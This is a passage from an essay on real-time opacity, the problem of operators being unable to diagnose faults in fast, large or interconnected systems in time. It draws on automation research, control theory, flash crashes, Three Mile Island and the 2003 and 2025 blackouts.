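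Schliesser added the clause to show that this ignorance is "pragmatic in character". He suggests that one could model it as a trade-off between the benefit of a process's output and the cost of watching the process. The trading firm might have paid an engineer to watch the price feed all day, which would have made *T*₂ very short. If the firm decided that the engineer would cost more than the losses she was likely to prevent, it accepted some real-time opacity to save money. He allows that some opacity may have a different source. The firm could not have known the 2:04 prices at 2:03, however much it spent.

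Monitoring a process can also create new things to monitor. In an example Schliesser takes from Rousseau, a ruler who cannot survey a whole nation in real time appoints officials to help, but then cannot survey the officials. Inspectors could watch them, but somebody would have to watch the inspectors. An engineer who installs a program to monitor a price feed has a smaller version of this problem, because the program may freeze too.

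A later post shows how easily people confuse knowing causes in time with knowing them eventually. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, discusses the flight recorders that help investigators explain plane crashes. Recorders are not always enough, and investigators often have to reassemble the wreckage in a hangar as well. One reader commented that opacity in Humphreys's sense depends on whether experts can reconstruct the causes of a failure, and that aircraft therefore have little of it.

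That comment describes traceability. Investigators may take months to reconstruct a crash, but the pilots had two minutes to discover its causes. Schliesser had told another reader that opacity is relative to the responsible agent, and in the cockpit those agents are the pilots.

Another commenter, D. S. Battistoli, distinguished knowing causes in time from tracing them later. A ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy produced a certain result, so people may learn later what they could not have known at the time. Battistoli argued that, as far as anyone knows, no auditor could do the same for a large language model. Schliesser replied that future developments might make the internal steps of such models easier to audit. If Battistoli is right, a model's operators can be unable to learn the causes of its output either in time or later, which leaves them worse off than the trading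 firm.

### Systems that nobody can predict

Two better-known ideas can look like real-time opacity because they also concern systems that follow fixed rules but that people still cannot know. Both are about predicting what a system will do.

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they dominate the outcome. One example is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). A small error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, on average. An error of one part in ten million therefore grows as large as the result itself after about 23 steps, so a forecaster who has only rounded measurements can predict only a limited number of steps ahead.

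A chaotic system can still be traced, because an investigator with an exact record of the starting number can replay every step. But chaos is neither necessary nor sufficient for real-time opacity. The trading program was not chaotic during the fault, since it was comparing each new price with an average that no longer moved. And engineers can't predict every swirl in a tank of turbulent liquid, but they can read the thermometer and close a valve before the tank overheats.

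Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if finding its outcome takes about as much computation as the process itself. Wiener's similar-sounding remark, that people may not understand a machine in much less time than it takes to run, is about how long people need to understand behaviour rather than how much work it takes to calculate it.

An operator can sometimes get ahead of an irreducible process with a faster computer. A copy that runs a hundred times as fast on the same inputs finishes first, even though it performs every step. The program with the frozen feed was the reverse case, because its trades could be predicted without running every step. With the average stuck at $41.07, it would sell at any higher price and buy at any lower one. The two people needed no better method of calculation to see this, but they did need to know that the average was stuck.

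### Reading 600,000 lines

A fault can be opaque in real time even if every step is easy to understand. Suppose a program issues 10,000 simple orders a second for one minute and logs each one in a line such as "sold 200 shares at $41.07". An operator who reads one line a second would need almost seven days without a break to read all 600,000 lines, or about 21 days at eight hours a day.

By the end of the minute she has read 60 lines, which cover the first six thousandths of a second. No one has hidden anything from her, and she understands each line she reads.

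The firm could hire 10,000 readers, who together would keep up with the program. But suppose the program mistakenly carried out the same order twice, in lines 300,000 apart. Two different readers would see those lines, and each would see an ordinary sale. To find the error by comparing every line with every other, the readers would have to check about 180 billion pairs.

One objection is that nobody reads logs this way. An engineer would type a query, which asks a computer to pick out certain lines. A query for repeated order numbers would find the two sales within seconds, because half a million short lines are very little for a computer to search. Seven days is only how long it would take to read the log, which the operator never had to do.

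This objection is correct about reading, but the engineer has to know what to ask. The query for repeated order numbers, for example, would not reveal a frozen price feed. Suppose each line has 20 entries, such as the time, the price and the order number, and the fault shows up only as an odd relation between two of them. There are 190 pairs. If the engineer needs ten seconds to write a query for each pair and look at the result, checking them all takes about 32 minutes, and some pairs may need more than one query.

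She could write the 190 queries in advance and have the computer run them every minute, which would catch any fault that matches one of them. But if each query raises a false alarm in one ordinary minute out of a hundred, she will receive about 740 false alarms in a trading day of six and a half hours. She would also need time to decide which alarms matter.

So the objection succeeds for faults that someone has anticipated precisely enough to write a good query for, but it is much weaker for new ones. A fault that was opaque the first time can therefore be clear the second, because an engineer who has traced it knows what to query.

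### Why the cause looks obvious the next day

Unlike the two people at the screen, the next morning's engineer also knows that something went badly wrong and roughly when. People who know an event's outcome tend to overestimate how easily anyone could have foreseen it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias can make a fault that was opaque in real time look like carelessness.

The line recorded at 2:02:51 seems obvious once the engineer has found it. But suppose that on an ordinary afternoon the price stays the same for nine seconds or more on forty occasions because nobody trades. An operator who treated every such pause as a frozen feed would needlessly switch the program off forty times. The engineer doesn't think about those pauses, because he is only asked to explain afternoons when something went wrong.

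Operators can still be at fault even after allowing for hindsight bias. If a red light marked "feed frozen" had been on for two minutes, the two people should have seen it, because it would have been visible at the time, regardless of what an investigator noticed later.

The firm could test whether the fault was opaque in real time. It could mix the records and screens from that afternoon, up to 2:03, with records from forty ordinary afternoons, and give them to experienced operators who do not know which is which. Each operator would have 119 seconds per afternoon to decide whether to switch the program off. If most of them switched it off for the bad afternoon and left it running for the others, the fault was not opaque in real time, and the two people missed something they could have known.

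## Speed and size

An operator can run out of time in a fast system because a fault does its harm sooner, which shortens the window. This can also happen in a large system, where the four tasks take longer because the operator has more readings to look through and more possible causes to tell apart.

### Checking a machine that decides faster

Speed can defeat an operator even on a day when nothing goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants where companies had handed control to computers and kept a person to watch them. Her argument about that person runs as follows:

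1. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it more quickly than a person, taking more dimensions into account and using more exact criteria.
2. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator.
3. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules.
4. He can only judge, more generally, whether its decisions look acceptable.
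5. But if the company uses the computer because human judgement is inadequate here, he has no good basis for accepting one decision and rejecting another.
6. The company has therefore given him an "impossible task".

Step 3 relies on the unstated premise that checking a decision takes a person about as long as making it. This is often false. Someone might need an hour to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 999,919, but can check the answer 991 × 1,009 in a minute. The trading program's rule was also easy to check, since anyone can see whether a price is above an average. For a rule that simple, step 3 is true only because the program applies it thousands of times a second.

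The operator could check a sample instead, which would expose a program that breaks its rule all the time but probably not one that rarely breaks it. If one decision in a thousand is wrong and she checks 60 of them, she has about a 6 percent chance of seeing a mistake.

Even a complete check would not have helped the two people at the trading firm, because their program was applying its rule correctly to a stale average. The later steps of the argument therefore matter more for them, and the weak premise in those steps is the one about human judgement. Companies also install computers because they are cheaper than people or don't get tired. Judging an outcome can also take much less skill than making the decision behind it. An operator who could not have calculated the right valve settings can still see that a tank is overflowing.

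Judging by outcomes works badly when the outcome arrives late or when good and bad decisions look alike, as they did at the trading firm. In a chemical plant, the automatic controls may hide signs of a fault. If a tank leaks, the controller opens the inlet further and the level stays where it should be, until the inlet is fully open and the level suddenly drops. Bainbridge calls this camouflage. Most of the intervention window can pass before the operator sees any sign of the fault.

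Bainbridge's argument covers only decisions that engineers can fully specify. In unusual cases without a rule, a person may well see something the computer misses, but he needs to know what state the plant is in. She reports that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching an automatic system lacks that feel, so if he has to act quickly, he acts on very little information.

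### How much information a controller needs

Bainbridge doesn't quantify how fast is too fast, but control engineers can, at least for simple systems, using the data-rate theorem. The theorem gives the minimum information per second that a controller must receive to keep an unstable system steady. Engineers including Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, proved versions of it in the early 2000s.

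Suppose a controller has to keep a temperature at a target. Let *x*ₖ be the distance from the target at step *k*, and *u*ₖ the correction that the controller makes. In the simplest case,

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *λx*ₖ + *u*ₖ.

If *λ* is one half, a deviation shrinks by itself. If *λ* is 2, it doubles at every step unless the controller corrects it.

Suppose *λ* is 2 and the controller knows only that the temperature lies within a range two degrees wide. One step later, the range is four degrees wide. A sensor can then send one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question such as whether the temperature is in the upper half of the range. The answer narrows the range back to two degrees, and the controller can aim its correction at the middle of the new range. One bit per step is just enough to stop the uncertainty from growing. With less, the uncertainty grows without limit, and eventually the temperature does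 too.

In general, a message of *R* bits can divide the range into 2ᴿ parts, while the system stretches it by a factor of |*λ*|. The controller gains ground only if 2ᴿ is larger than |*λ*|, which means that *R* must be larger than log₂|*λ*|. A system with several independent ways of drifting off target has a *λ* for each of them, and the requirements add up:

*R* > Σ log₂|*λ*ᵢ|, summed over every *i* for which |*λ*ᵢ| > 1.

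The values |*λ*ᵢ| above 1 belong to the system's "unstable modes", the deviations that grow if nobody corrects them. Each unstable mode adds its own stream of messages for the channel to carry. According to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, this is also true when the channel is noisy. Deviations that die out by themselves add nothing, so a plant could add a thousand tanks that settle without help and its channel would have no more messages to carry.

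The formula is simpler in seconds. To control a disturbance that doubles every *d* seconds, a controller needs more than 1/*d* bits per second. If the disturbance doubles every 0.1 seconds, the controller needs more than 10 bits per second. It needs the same rate to control ten independent disturbances that each double every second, because each one requires more than 1 bit per second.

| Independent disturbances | Each one doubles every | Information needed, in bits per second |
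|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | more than 10 |
| 10 | 1 second | more than 10 |
| 600 | 1 minute | more than 10 |
| 600 | 1 second | more than 600 |

Speed and size therefore both use up the controller's limited capacity. A controller that can barely cope with ten disturbances can cope with twenty if they all grow half as fast. A system that is only moderately fast and moderately large can also overwhelm its controller.

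### What one person can handle

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. If they are right, any one of the first three rows of the table is too much for one person to manage.

An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. This rate counts only the differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key slightly harder does not.

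Typists might be limited by how fast their fingers move, so Zheng and Meister also looked at contests that separate looking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, the player studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record holder took in one of them in roughly 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached almost 18 bits per second. Other tasks range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Zheng and Meister consider many of these figures reliable only to within a factor of two.

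Critics have mostly questioned what the number leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but thought that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. That objection matters less for an operator than for a theory of the brain, because diagnosing a strange fault is conscious work. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure contested and puts the serial stage of human thought at tens of bits per second. Even at 50 bits per second, a person could handle only five times as many disturbances as at 10, which is still far too few for the last row of the table.

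The comparison with the theorem has other weaknesses. This form of the theorem applies to linear systems, in which doubling a deviation doubles its effect. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that similar methods can keep a linear system near one point and keep it under control from any starting point, but that these are fundamentally different problems for a nonlinear system. The simple formula also assumes that the controller knows exactly how the system behaves, but an operator facing a new fault does not. Okano and Ishii (2012), in *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels*, derive conditions for controllers without exact knowledge, and these also depend on how uncertain the controller is and how often messages get lost.

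The calculation above also leaves out delay, which is a serious handicap for people because they take about a second to notice a signal and react to it. In that second, the disturbance that doubles every 0.1 seconds grows by a factor of 1,024, while each of the ten slower ones only doubles. The two cases need the same number of bits, but a person has a realistic chance only in the slower one. A firm can also divide ten independent slow disturbances among several people, but dividing one fast disturbance wouldn't help because each person would still be a second late.

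An operator without colleagues has to deal with the ten disturbances in sequence. Zheng and Meister describe central human thinking as strictly serial. When two tasks compete, the second has to wait, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time.

The theorem's most generous assumption is that the sensor sends exactly the information the controller lacks, as it does in the temperature example. Real instruments send a great deal that the operator already knows or doesn't need. The two people at the trading firm had 119 seconds to decide whether to switch the program off. That choice requires at most one bit, so they needed less than a hundredth of a bit per second. Their capacity was more than a thousand times that, but they still failed because their screen didn't show the bit they needed.

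Experiments on reaction time show how easy the choice would have been with the right display. Zheng and Meister describe a classic experiment by Hick (1952) in which people pressed the key that matched whichever of two to ten lamps lit up. Reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, and later work put the rate at which people process information in this task at about 5 bits per second. At that rate, a choice among four equally likely lamps takes about 0.4 seconds. With a lamp for each of the four explanations, two well-practised people could have picked the right one almost immediately. But the firm could have built those lamps only if it had thought of the frozen feed beforehand.

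The theorem therefore sets a minimum rate at which an operator must handle information. If controlling a system takes more bits per second than a person can handle, no display will let that person control it by hand. Even a person who can handle the required rate may fail if they don't get the right information.

### Three Mile Island and the alarm flood

Operators can fail to understand a large system in time even when it isn't especially fast. Early on 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to one reactor's steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted.

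The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. A computer printed a list of the alarms, but the printer fell more than two hours behind, so the operators could not read the record in time, though it would later help investigators.

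Engineers now call this an alarm flood. The British guide EEMUA 191 and the American standard ISA-18.2, both widely used, treat a long-run average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator. Under ISA-18.2, a flood begins at roughly ten alarms in ten minutes. The hundred alarms at Three Mile Island would have come at ten times that rate even if they had been spread over ten minutes.

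However, a person could have read them all. Suppose a control room has 1,024 different alarms, so that naming one takes at most 10 bits. A hundred alarms in five minutes then come to a little over 3 bits per second, well within Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10. The recommended average of one alarm every ten minutes comes to a sixtieth of a bit per second, 600 times less than their estimate. Engineers leave this margin because reading an alarm is the smallest part of dealing with it. The operator also has to work out what caused it, whether it matters more than the last one, and what to do.

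Alarms that share a cause make this harder. One stuck valve can change the pressure, water level and temperature in several places, and each change may set off an alarm. An operator who treats each alarm separately sees dozens of problems when there is only one. Bainbridge, writing four years after the accident, accepted that nobody can find the right part of a large plant quickly without alarms, but warned that "a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse rather than help".

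The flood of alarms only partly explains the accident. A light on the control panel went out when the control system signalled the relief valve to close, and the operators wrongly took this to mean that it had closed. Another instrument seemed to show that the cooling system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the leaked water. Those two readings might have misled them just as badly without any alarms. But the flood made it harder to notice other readings that didn't fit, and the operators had a long time to notice them. The leak stopped more than two hours after the start, when somebody thought to close a second valve in the same pipe.

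### Price changes that last less than a second

Share markets have the opposite problem, because some price changes end before anyone can notice them. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched the prices of many US shares from 2006 to 2011 for brief, extreme changes. They counted a fall as a crash if the price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and dropped by more than 0.8 percent in under 1.5 seconds. A spike was a rise that met the same criteria in reverse. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or at least twelve per trading day across the market. One crash they show lasted 25 milliseconds.

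The researchers compared these durations with human reaction times. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need at least about a second to notice such a cue and physically respond. The sizes of events that lasted longer than a second followed a power law, in which events of twice the size are rarer by the same factor at every scale. This pattern broke down as the researchers included shorter events. They put the change at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes, and took it as a sign that only machines are trading below those times.

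Their explanation is that fast programs have to be simple, so many of them do the same thing. In their model, *N* traders watch the last *m* price movements, each recorded as up or down, and choose among strategies for responding to them. There are 2ᵐ⁺¹ substantially different strategies. When *N* is smaller than this, few traders share a strategy and their orders largely cancel out, but when *N* is larger, crowds of traders buy or sell together.

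With 1,000 traders and a memory of 12 price movements, the model has 8,192 different strategies, and its formula gives a typical price fluctuation of about 30 units. With a memory of only three movements, there are 16 strategies, so about 60 traders share each one, and the typical fluctuation is at least 144 units. When strategies are this crowded, fluctuations grow in proportion to the number of traders, rather than roughly with its square root as in the uncrowded case.

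The count of events is solid, but the inference from the break in the pattern to human reaction times is weaker. The data don't identify the traders, so nobody can see whether people drop out below 650 milliseconds. Johnson and colleagues explain the different figures for crashes and spikes by suggesting that most traders own shares and so react faster to a fall than to a rise. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the numbers. They acknowledge that other explanations may be possible and that deciding between them may require data on traders' identities.

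Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, offered a different explanation within the year. They examined 5,140 events that met the same definition, from four very volatile months in 2008 and 2010, and traced them to the rules for sending orders between exchanges. US rules forbid an exchange to fill an order at a worse price than the best one displayed at another exchange. They protect only the best price at each exchange, not the orders waiting behind it. A trader can also use an intermarket sweep order, which tells an exchange to trade at once without checking other exchanges, but the trader must simultaneously send orders to those exchanges to take their best prices.

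Suppose exchange A has buyers for 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.95 and 100 at $9.80. Exchange B has buyers for 100 shares at $10.00 and 1,000 at $9.99. A trader sends sweep orders to sell 100 shares on B and 300 on A. B's best buyers get their 100 shares, as the rule requires. The order on A fills at all three prices, and the price there falls by 2 percent, although buyers on B would have paid $9.99 for the last 200 shares.

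Golub and colleagues classified 67.85 percent of the events as starting with sweep orders. In another 4.64 percent, an exchange passed part of an ordinary order to a competitor with a better price and then filled the rest from its own thin book. They could not classify the remaining 27.51 percent. The average event lasted 413 milliseconds and moved the price by 2.45 percent in 19 trades. In one event in October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 percent in less than 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, and all but the first trade came from sweep orders.

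This is good evidence about how the price fell, because exchanges mark sweep trades in the public record, but it is weaker evidence about why someone sent the orders. The pattern could come from a single careless seller or, as in Johnson's model, from a crowd of similar programs that all use sweep orders. Golub and colleagues suspect high-frequency traders too, partly because ordinary investors have no access to sweep orders, but they present this as speculation.

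Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, doubt that it matters who was trading. They studied 100 heavily traded shares in each of two years and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The largest jumps tended to come after little trading, and the gap between the best bid and the best ask had usually begun to widen before the event. Both findings suggest that the order book held few orders. They think many events probably happen because traders cancel waiting orders, which leaves gaps in the book, and a market order then moves the price across one. Both people and programs can cancel orders. Henrichs et al. don't rule out other causes, and they note that access to the full order book would help settle the question.

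Three groups of researchers with detailed price records and years to study them have not agreed on why these events happen. The records show every trade, but tracing an event to its cause would also require the senders' identities and the orders missing from the records.

The disagreement makes little difference to an operator during such an event. If a crash lasts 25 milliseconds and a person needs a second to press a button, *T*₄ is longer than *W*, so the event is too fast to stop by hand rather than opaque in real time. The public price feed may also be out of date. In 38 percent of the events that Golub and colleagues studied, the feed still showed best orders that traders had already cancelled.

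But these events often come in clusters, which gives operators a second, longer window to act. On 28 January 2021, when small investors were driving up the prices of several shares, Henrichs and colleagues counted 444 events in American Airlines shares alone. Nobody could have stopped the first by hand. An operator at a firm trading the shares had time to stop its program before most of the others, but would first have had to work out whether the program was helping to cause them.

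## Interconnection

Simple parts can behave in unexpected ways when they affect one another. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. Every day, seller A set its price at 0.998 times seller B's, and B set its price at 1.27 times A's. Each rule made sense alone, since A wanted to be slightly cheaper and B probably planned to buy A's copy if a customer ordered one. Together, the rules raised both prices by about 27 percent a day, until B was asking nearly $24 million.

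Either seller could have described its own rule in a sentence, but the growth came from multiplying the two rules. To foresee it, someone had to know both rules and know that each used the other's result. The operator of an interconnected system must know the same things about many more parts, and may have only minutes to learn them.

### How the number of links grows

A system of *n* parts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each part can pair with *n* − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. If an engineer needs one minute to check whether two parts are affecting each other, the total time grows quickly:

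| Parts | Pairs | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 minutes |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 83 hours |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 347 days |

Faults that arise only when three parts interact are harder still to find, since 100 parts contain 161,700 groups of three.

These numbers overstate the difficulty of most real systems, where most pairs of parts do not interact. If each of 1,000 parts depends on only three others, the system has 3,000 links, and good documentation will list them. But it will list only the links that designers intended. Two programs with no link in the design can still slow each other down if they run on the same machine.

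A symptom can appear far from its cause even when each part of a system has only a few links to others. In the Flash Crash of 2010, a fall in share futures spread to individual shares. Suppose the trading firm with the frozen price feed has a second program that buys futures whenever the first one sells shares, and a third that moves cash to pay the deposits on those futures. When the feed freezes, the first program sells too many shares, the second buys too many futures, and the third empties the cash account. All three programs are following their rules, and the first person to notice may be a clerk whose payment to a supplier fails. The frozen feed is four steps back from the failed payment, so if each step has three possible explanations, it is one of 81 possibilities.

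### What a display can hide

Control theory has an exact test for whether a display gives enough information to work out what is happening inside a system. A system is "observable" if its outputs over some interval determine its internal state. For a linear system, let the state *x* be a list of *n* numbers, such as the holdings of *n* trading programs. A matrix *A* describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and a matrix *C* describes what the display shows:

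*x*ₖ₊₁ = *Ax*ₖ and *y*ₖ = *Cx*ₖ.

The first reading is *y*₀ = *Cx*₀, the next is *y*₁ = *CAx*₀, and the one after that is *y*₂ = *CA*²*x*₀. Each reading therefore adds an equation for the starting state. Rudolf Kalman, who developed this theory around 1960, showed that the system is observable exactly when

rank [*C*; *CA*; *CA*²; … ; *CA*ⁿ⁻¹] = *n*,

where the semicolons mean that each block sits below the previous one. The rank is the number of independent rows, so the condition requires *n* independent equations for the *n* unknown numbers. Readings after the first *n* never add another independent equation.

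Suppose a firm runs two programs that trade shares of different companies, and its operators see only the total number of shares on a screen, so that *C* = (1 1). Program P holds +1,000 shares. Program Q holds −1,000, meaning it has sold 1,000 borrowed shares and must buy them back. The screen reads zero, as it would if the firm held nothing, although the firm loses money if P's company falls or Q's company rises. If neither holding changes, *CA* is also (1 1), so the matrix with rows *C* and *CA* has rank 1 instead of 2. The screen will read zero all day, and the operators cannot work out the holdings even from a perfect record of its readings.

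If Q's holding doubles every minute while P's stays the same, *CA* becomes (1 2) and the rank is 2. The next reading is 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. Only one pair of starting holdings gives a reading of zero followed by −1,000, so one more minute is enough to determine both holdings.

With a third program, R, the wait can be longer. Suppose P's holding stays the same, Q's doubles every minute and R's triples:

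| Time | P | Q | R | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:03 | 1,000 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2:04 | 1,000 | −4,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 2:05 | 1,000 | −8,000 | 9,000 | 2,000 |

Until 2:05, the readings are consistent with a firm that has no holdings. Because the rows (1 1 1), (1 2 3) and (1 4 9) are linearly independent, anyone who knows the growth rates can calculate all three starting holdings once the third reading arrives. If the firm had to act before 2:05, its operators could not have known the state in time, though an investigator could still recover it exactly from a record of the same screen.

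So a system can pass Kalman's test and still be opaque in real time. The test also assumes exact readings. If Q's holding grew by only 1 percent a minute in the two-program example and the screen rounded to the nearest hundred shares, the screen would keep showing zero for four minutes. The operator must also know *A*, which a fault may have changed. If she believes both holdings are constant, she can tell from a reading of −1,000 that something is wrong but not which program to stop.

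Separate lines for P, Q and R would solve the problem, but one person cannot read a line for every variable in a large system. Designers therefore choose which variables to show, and they can choose well only if they know which ones will matter.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that the designers of some systems cannot foresee all the ways small failures might interact. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he argued that such systems will sooner or later have accidents caused by these unforeseen interactions. He called the accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are common.

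Perrow classified systems along two dimensions. Interactions are "linear" if they follow an expected and visible sequence, as on an assembly line where a stoppage at one station starves the next. They are "complex" if parts affect one another in unplanned ways that operators do not see or at once understand. Coupling is "tight" if processes follow one another quickly, in a fixed order, with little slack to pause or substitute. If it is loose, people can wait, reorder the work or improvise. His examples include:

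| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interactions | Post offices, most manufacturing | Dams, power grids |
| Complex interactions | Universities, research firms | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |

When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, its operators lack the time they need to work out what is happening. A university also has many unexpected interactions, but a problem such as a timetable clash can wait a few days. Dams can fail quickly, though usually for reasons that engineers understand.

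Perrow also thought that such systems have to be run in two contradictory ways. Because their interactions are complex, people on the spot need to be free to investigate and try things. But because the systems are also tightly coupled, one person's improvisation may make things worse elsewhere, so everyone needs to follow a rehearsed central plan immediately. He believed no organisation could do both well.

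Researchers at Berkeley found organisations that appeared to combine centralised and decentralised authority. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) describes American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had few serious accidents despite dangerous, fast-moving work. A carrier's crew follows a strict chain of command in routine operations. When the pace rises, authority moves to whoever has the relevant skill, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Constant training and overlapping checks help the crew catch mistakes early.

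Scott Sagan answered in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that a good record can hide near misses. He studied the American nuclear weapons system, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Aircraft carriers are also a special case because their crews learn how the parts usually interact by repeating the same operations thousands of times. That experience helps much less with an interaction that has never happened before.

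Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, criticized the theory itself in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999). He argued that Perrow offered no way to measure complexity or coupling, so anyone can call a system complex after it has failed. He also argued that the theory covers very few accidents, and he later questioned whether it was needed to explain even Three Mile Island. A similar relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and its operators had misread the situation in much the same way, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

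Perrow had accepted that most accidents have simpler causes, so the rarity of system accidents doesn't refute him. He could also reply that hindsight bias makes the missed warning look clearer than it was. But neither reply answers the complaint about measurement, which is serious.

The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues criticised both camps in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), arguing that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system made entirely of reliable parts can still be dangerous. In 1999, the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software mistook a jolt from its unfolding legs for touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software each did what their designers had specified. Leveson concludes that engineers should treat safety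 as a control problem, designing the system so that dangerous interactions cannot occur. Perrow also wanted designers to reduce complexity and coupling where they could. He and Leveson disagreed about how often designers can do this, which depends partly on whether anyone has authority over the whole system.

Whether or not accidents are inevitable, Perrow's two dimensions affect the two sides of the inequality that defines real-time opacity. Complex interactions lengthen the diagnosis, *T*₂, and tight coupling shortens the window, *W*. Electricity grids show both effects, although Perrow placed them on the linear side of his chart.

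### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It started in northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the network. At 2:14 p.m., the company's alarm program stopped working. Operators relied on this program for visual and audible indications of events on their part of the grid, according to IT World Canada.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of FirstEnergy's main lines failed after touching trees that, EEPower reports, the company had failed to trim. When a line fails, its current shifts at once to the remaining lines, which heat up, sag and become more likely to fail too. No alarm sounded. Other companies and customers phoned about odd readings, but the operators trusted their own screens, which showed no problem. Operators see no alarms whether the grid is healthy or the alarm program has failed, just as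 the firm's total is zero whether it holds nothing or two large positions that cancel out.

The operators did not realise something was wrong with their alarms until about 3:42, nearly an hour and a half after the failure. FirstEnergy's computer staff had received automatic messages by 2:54 that the servers running the program were down, and restarted the servers without telling the control room.

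The regional coordinator was supposed to monitor several companies' networks. It used a state estimator, a program that applies the idea of observability by calculating conditions across a grid from a limited set of measurements. An analyst had turned off the estimator's automatic runs to correct an error and forgotten to turn them back on.

At 4:06, FirstEnergy's overloaded Sammis–Star line failed, and the blackout began to spread beyond Ohio. Most of the collapse took about three minutes, from 4:10 to 4:13. Nobody could have diagnosed the trouble, agreed on a response with neighbouring companies and carried it out in that time.

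The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded that cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 might have averted the blackout. The operators could have done this but lacked the information that would have prompted them to try. That fits the definition of real-time opacity, but it is weak evidence that interconnection was to blame, because a working alarm program would have shown them which lines had failed. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and puts the responsibility on the organisations' decisions, a view close to Hopkins's.

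The alarm program itself fits Perrow's account better. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), engineers needed about eight weeks to find the fault in about four million lines of code. It was a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes happen to act in a particular order. Two parts of the program, each of which would have worked correctly without the other, had changed the same data at the same moment, which left the program stuck in an endless loop.

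### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout is harder to blame on broken instruments. It cut off more than 50 million people, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in under 90 seconds. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) gives the direct cause as overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability.

In an alternating-current grid, some power, called reactive power, moves back and forth between the network and connected equipment without doing useful work. If generators and other equipment absorb too little of it, the voltage rises. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* explains that high voltages are most common when the transmission network is lightly loaded, as on a sunny day when solar panels meet much of the local demand.

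Under Spanish rules at the time, most renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. For example, a plant that absorbed 10 units while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 5 if its output fell to 50. A plant could therefore push the voltage up by producing less. If the voltage rose too far, protective equipment disconnected plants. Those plants then absorbed no reactive power, so the voltage rose further.

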